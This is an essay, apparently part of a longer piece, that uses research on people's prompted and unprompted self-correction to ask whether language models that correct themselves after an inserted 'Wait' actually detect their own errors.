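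More training makes a strategy last longer, but the strategy may still not carry over to similar tasks. Brown and Campione describe ten trainees who learned to rehearse over 12 days. Eight of them were still rehearsing six months later. The researchers then gave them a similar memory task, but they showed no sign of rehearsing and did no better than people who had received no training. Brown and Campione judge a training programme by whether performance improves, whether the improvement lasts, and whether it carries over to new situations. A child who rehearses only when told to meets the first standard but fails the other two.

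### Cues that carry no content

Some people with brain injuries understand what they are supposed to do but lose track of it once absorbed in something else. Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of Executive Function*, gave ten patients the Hotel test, in which they had 15 minutes to do some of each of five tasks. Finishing all five would have taken more than an hour, so they had to watch the time and switch. The patients did significantly worse than volunteers of similar age and IQ, often because they stayed too long on one task.

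The patients also took the test with brief tones that interrupted them and cued them to think about their overall goal but did not indicate which task they had neglected. They did significantly better, and on important measures they no longer differed significantly from the volunteers, though with only ten patients the comparison could have missed a remaining difference. Manly and colleagues suggest that such cues can help show whether a patient performs poorly because of neglecting the goal or because of poor memory or comprehension. On this reasoning, a patient who improves with the tones has the abilities the test requires but does not reliably stop to think without a prompt.

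A simpler possible explanation is that patients switched to another task at every tone. Their usual mistake was to stay on one task, so switching would have improved their performance even if they reviewed nothing.

An experiment by Fish, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Rehabilitation of executive dysfunction following brain injury*, is harder to explain in this way. They taught 20 people with brain injuries to link the phrase "STOP!" with pausing and reviewing what they intended to do. The participants then had to phone a voicemail service at four set times a day for ten days. On five randomly chosen days, the researchers sent them eight text messages reading only "STOP!", none within an hour of a set time.

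Participants did much better at making the calls on days with messages. Pausing when a message arrived could not by itself produce a call more than an hour later, so something had to keep the intention active until then. Fish and colleagues propose that the messages increased participants' monitoring of their goals. The messages may also have carried some information, because a text from the researchers could remind people that they were in a study and had calls to make. But participants still had to remember the call times and notice when each one came.

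The researchers timed the messages without regard to whether anyone had forgotten a call, much as the program appends "Wait" under a blanket policy. If Fish and colleagues are right, a trigger with no information about how things are going can still lead to monitoring, because the person who receives it has that information or can find it.

Neither experiment was meant to show that the patients had recovered. The case report *Longterm compensatory treatment of organizational deficits* notes that such patients still have trouble starting a strategy even after promising results from training, so researchers have proposed portable devices to remind them of it. A patient who carries one may manage her day well, as a short-sighted person sees well with glasses, but she still has the impairment.

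### Warnings and hints about a bat and a ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten, the bat would cost only 90 cents more. In a series of experiments published in 2023, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tried to get people to correct this mistake. In effect, they did more and more of the checking for the participants. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) gives their main figures.

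| What the researchers added | What it supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 13% right |
| A warning to be careful because many people miss the problem | A reason to check | 23% right |
| A hint that ten cents is not the answer | Detection of the error | 17 to 23 points more than without the hint |
| A request to consider whether the answer could be five | A possible correction | 31% right |
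| The answer, with an instruction to enter it | The correction | 77% right |

The researchers randomly assigned people to see the warning or not, so the difference between the first two rows is a fair measure of its effect. The other rows come from other experiments, so small differences between them and the first two mean little. The warning in the second row most resembles an inserted "Wait", because it encourages a check without revealing anything about a particular answer. It raised the success rate by only 10 points, and the effects of other warnings ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 17. However, people saw the warning before they answered, whereas a program appends "Wait" afterwards.

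Almost everyone can subtract ten cents from a dollar, so people who failed after a warning either didn't check or checked badly. Another experiment suggests that bad checking is part of the problem. According to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from Meyer's university, the researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and hardly anyone thought the prices differed by $100. Three-quarters of the people who had worked out the same prices for themselves tried to justify the claim that the difference was $100. Language models have a similar blind spot for errors in their own turn.

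In three of the hint experiments, people answered first and were then told that ten cents was wrong. Their success rate rose by 16 to 22 points. Meyer and Frederick call people "careless" if they then found the right answer and "hopeless" if they still failed. The careless could correct the error but had not noticed it. Another blog post, Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), says participants should have been paid for right answers because some may have been joking, but that this probably doesn't explain the results.

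These experiments show why people should be credited with a check for what they do after a prompt, not just for having been prompted. A person who reads "be careful", subtracts, and finds that the difference is 90 cents has checked her own answer, while someone who reads the same words and writes ten cents may have done nothing.

Noticing an error and fixing it are also partly separate abilities. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight problems with tempting wrong answers. Participants averaged 2.7 right. After learning which answers were wrong and trying those again, they averaged 3.9, correcting about 23 per cent of their errors (1.2 out of 5.3). The researchers asked them to revise only wrong answers, so the result does not show whether they would have kept the right ones.

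The first score was much better at predicting who would avoid tempting mistakes on problems without mathematics, while the second was much better at predicting skill with numbers. A high score after correction is therefore weak evidence that someone notices her errors unaided. Likewise, a model's good performance after "Wait" is weak evidence that it detects its errors without the prompt.

### Who starts a repair and who makes it

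Research on conversation offers a simpler way to describe these cases. In 1977 the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks studied repair, their term for how speakers deal with slips, mishearings and other trouble in talk. They distinguished who initiates a repair from who carries it out, which gives four combinations.

| | Speaker carries out the repair | Listener carries out the repair |
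|---|---|---|
| Speaker initiates | "We met on Tuesday, no, Wednesday." | "We met that man, what's his name?" "Mark." |
| Listener initiates | "We met on Tuesday." "Tuesday?" "Sorry, Wednesday." | "We met on Tuesday." "No, it was Wednesday." |

Schegloff and colleagues found that conversation strongly favours repair by the speaker. The speaker gets the first chance to correct herself, and listeners often wait a moment to let her do so. When a listener steps in, he usually points out a problem and leaves the speaker to fix it. A woman who replies "Sorry, Wednesday" when a listener questions the day she gave has still corrected herself, even though he prompted her.

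When someone inserts "Wait" and the model then corrects itself, that person has initiated the repair and the model has carried it out. The same is true when the model corrects itself after a user asks "are you sure?". If the user writes that raspberry has three r's, the user has made the repair. When the model generates the "Wait" itself and then makes a correction, it both initiates and carries out the repair.

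Listeners can also be more or less specific about where the trouble is. "Huh?" doesn't locate it, "who?" narrows it down to a person, and "you mean Wednesday?" offers a solution for the speaker to accept or reject. "Wait" is vague, like "huh?", so the model has to find any mistake itself. But a listener normally says "huh?" because he has had trouble hearing or understanding. The program that appends "Wait" is like a listener who says "huh?" after every sentence, and a speaker who knew this would stop taking it as a sign that she had said something wrong.

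The comparison is also inexact because a finished trace does not show whether the model generated the "Wait" or someone inserted it. In conversation, a listener speaks in his own turn, so everyone can tell who initiated the repair.

Schegloff and colleagues' scheme describes what people do in conversation, regardless of what goes on in their heads. Even a speaker who changes her answer whenever anyone says "huh?" has made a repair in their sense. Knowing where a model fits in the scheme therefore doesn't tell us whether it detected a mistake.

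### From other-regulation to self-regulation

Schegloff and colleagues thought that parents might correct young children more freely than adults correct each other, and suggested that this was a temporary arrangement for people still learning to monitor and correct themselves. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had built a theory of development around a similar idea, in which children first think together with other people and gradually learn to do it on their own.

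Brown, Bransford and colleagues (1982), in *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding*, describe this as a shift from other-regulation to self-regulation. At first the adult directs what the child does. Later they share the work, with the child taking the initiative and the adult stepping in when the child falters. Eventually the adult hands over control and mostly watches.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the transition with an experiment by Palincsar and Brown on seventh-grade pupils who could read words well but understood little of what they read. A tutor and a pupil took turns leading a discussion of each part of a text. The leader summarised the part, asked about anything unclear, and predicted what would come next. The pupils found this so hard at first that the tutor had to make up questions and summaries for them to copy. Over ten sessions, the share of their questions that were unclear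 or not really questions fell from 55 to 4 per cent, and the share of their summaries that captured the main idea rose from 11 to 60 per cent.

The pupils also read other passages alone and answered questions about them, and their scores rose from 10 to 85 per cent. This matters more than their progress in the sessions, because a pupil could learn to imitate the tutor's questions without understanding the text any better. Imitation would not have helped her much in answering questions about a new passage.

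On this account, prompted checking is an ordinary stage in learning to check, so it would be odd to call it fake. But tutoring succeeds only if the pupil eventually checks without the tutor. Psychologists can therefore praise a child for finding a mistake when asked, but worry if she still needs prompting years later.

Budget forcing resembles only the beginning of this process. The program gives the same help however well the model is doing, and it never hands responsibility for checking over to the model. The model's weights don't change either, so after a thousand insertions the model still depends on them as much as it did at the start.

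Training on reasoning traces is closer to the later stages, because the model learns to start re-checks that previously needed a prompt. In Tsui's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned a habit of correction from mostly non-mathematical traces and applied it to mathematics, so the habit transferred better than rehearsal did among Brown and Campione's trainees. But a model can also copy the manner of checking, as the pupils copied their tutor's questions.

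### Unprompted monitoring elsewhere

Psychologists who credit a prompted person with monitoring herself already know that people, even toddlers, correct themselves without being asked. Brown and colleagues describe children aged 2 to 3½ nesting cups. The younger and older children were equally likely to try to correct a mistake, but many of the younger ones just pressed harder on a cup that was too big, while older ones could take the stack apart at the right place and insert the missing cup.

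Toddlers also make more effort to keep track of things when they need to. In a hide-and-seek game, DeLoache and Brown hid a toy from children aged 18 to 23 months and watched what the children did while they waited to look for it. In an unfamiliar laboratory, the children looked at the hiding place, pointed to it or hovered near it twice as much as they did at home. They found the toy at least 85 per cent of the time in both places.

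Adults who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong may be monitoring their thinking too. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* describes research by Wim De Neys, who compared problems whose tempting answer is wrong with similar ones where it is right. People who gave the tempting answer were slower and less confident when it was wrong. They seem to have picked up a sign of trouble without being told anything was wrong, but they didn't act on it.

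Meyer and Frederick found that an absurd answer can also prompt people to check. When they reduced the difference in price between the bat and the ball, people slowed down and the success rate rose from 14 to 57 per cent. If the bat costs only ten cents more than the ball, for example, the easy subtraction gives the absurd result that the ball costs a dollar and the bat ten cents. They suggest that people check only roughly, and look harder when an answer is not even approximately right.

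Given this background, it is reasonable to assume that a person who finds her mistake after a prompt has used an ability she also uses at other times. The assumption is less safe for the patients with brain injuries, because an injury can damage that ability. Psychologists can still find out what these patients do on days without text messages.

Researchers have to establish the background separately for each language model, because two models can learn from very different data, while human beings develop in broadly similar ways. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" far more often after planted errors than after correct steps, and Jiang and colleagues found a signal in Qwen3-8B that fell before the model backtracked. Those results support the comparison with people for those two models, but they don't show that s1 was keeping track of its count of the r's in "raspberry". s1 could have learned from its 1,000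 traces to continue sensibly after "Wait" without learning to notice when it needed to re-check.

The right test for s1 would resemble De Neys's. Researchers would let it finish its traces without interference and compare right with wrong answers to the same questions. They would look for any difference in how readily it ended the trace, how widely it spread its probabilities, or how often it rechecked its work unprompted. If they found none, yet s1 reliably corrected its wrong answers and kept its right ones whenever a program added "Wait", it would be like a person who notices no errors until asked and then notices them reliably. None of the people in these studies is known to be like that, so the human cases would be little help in deciding what to call it.
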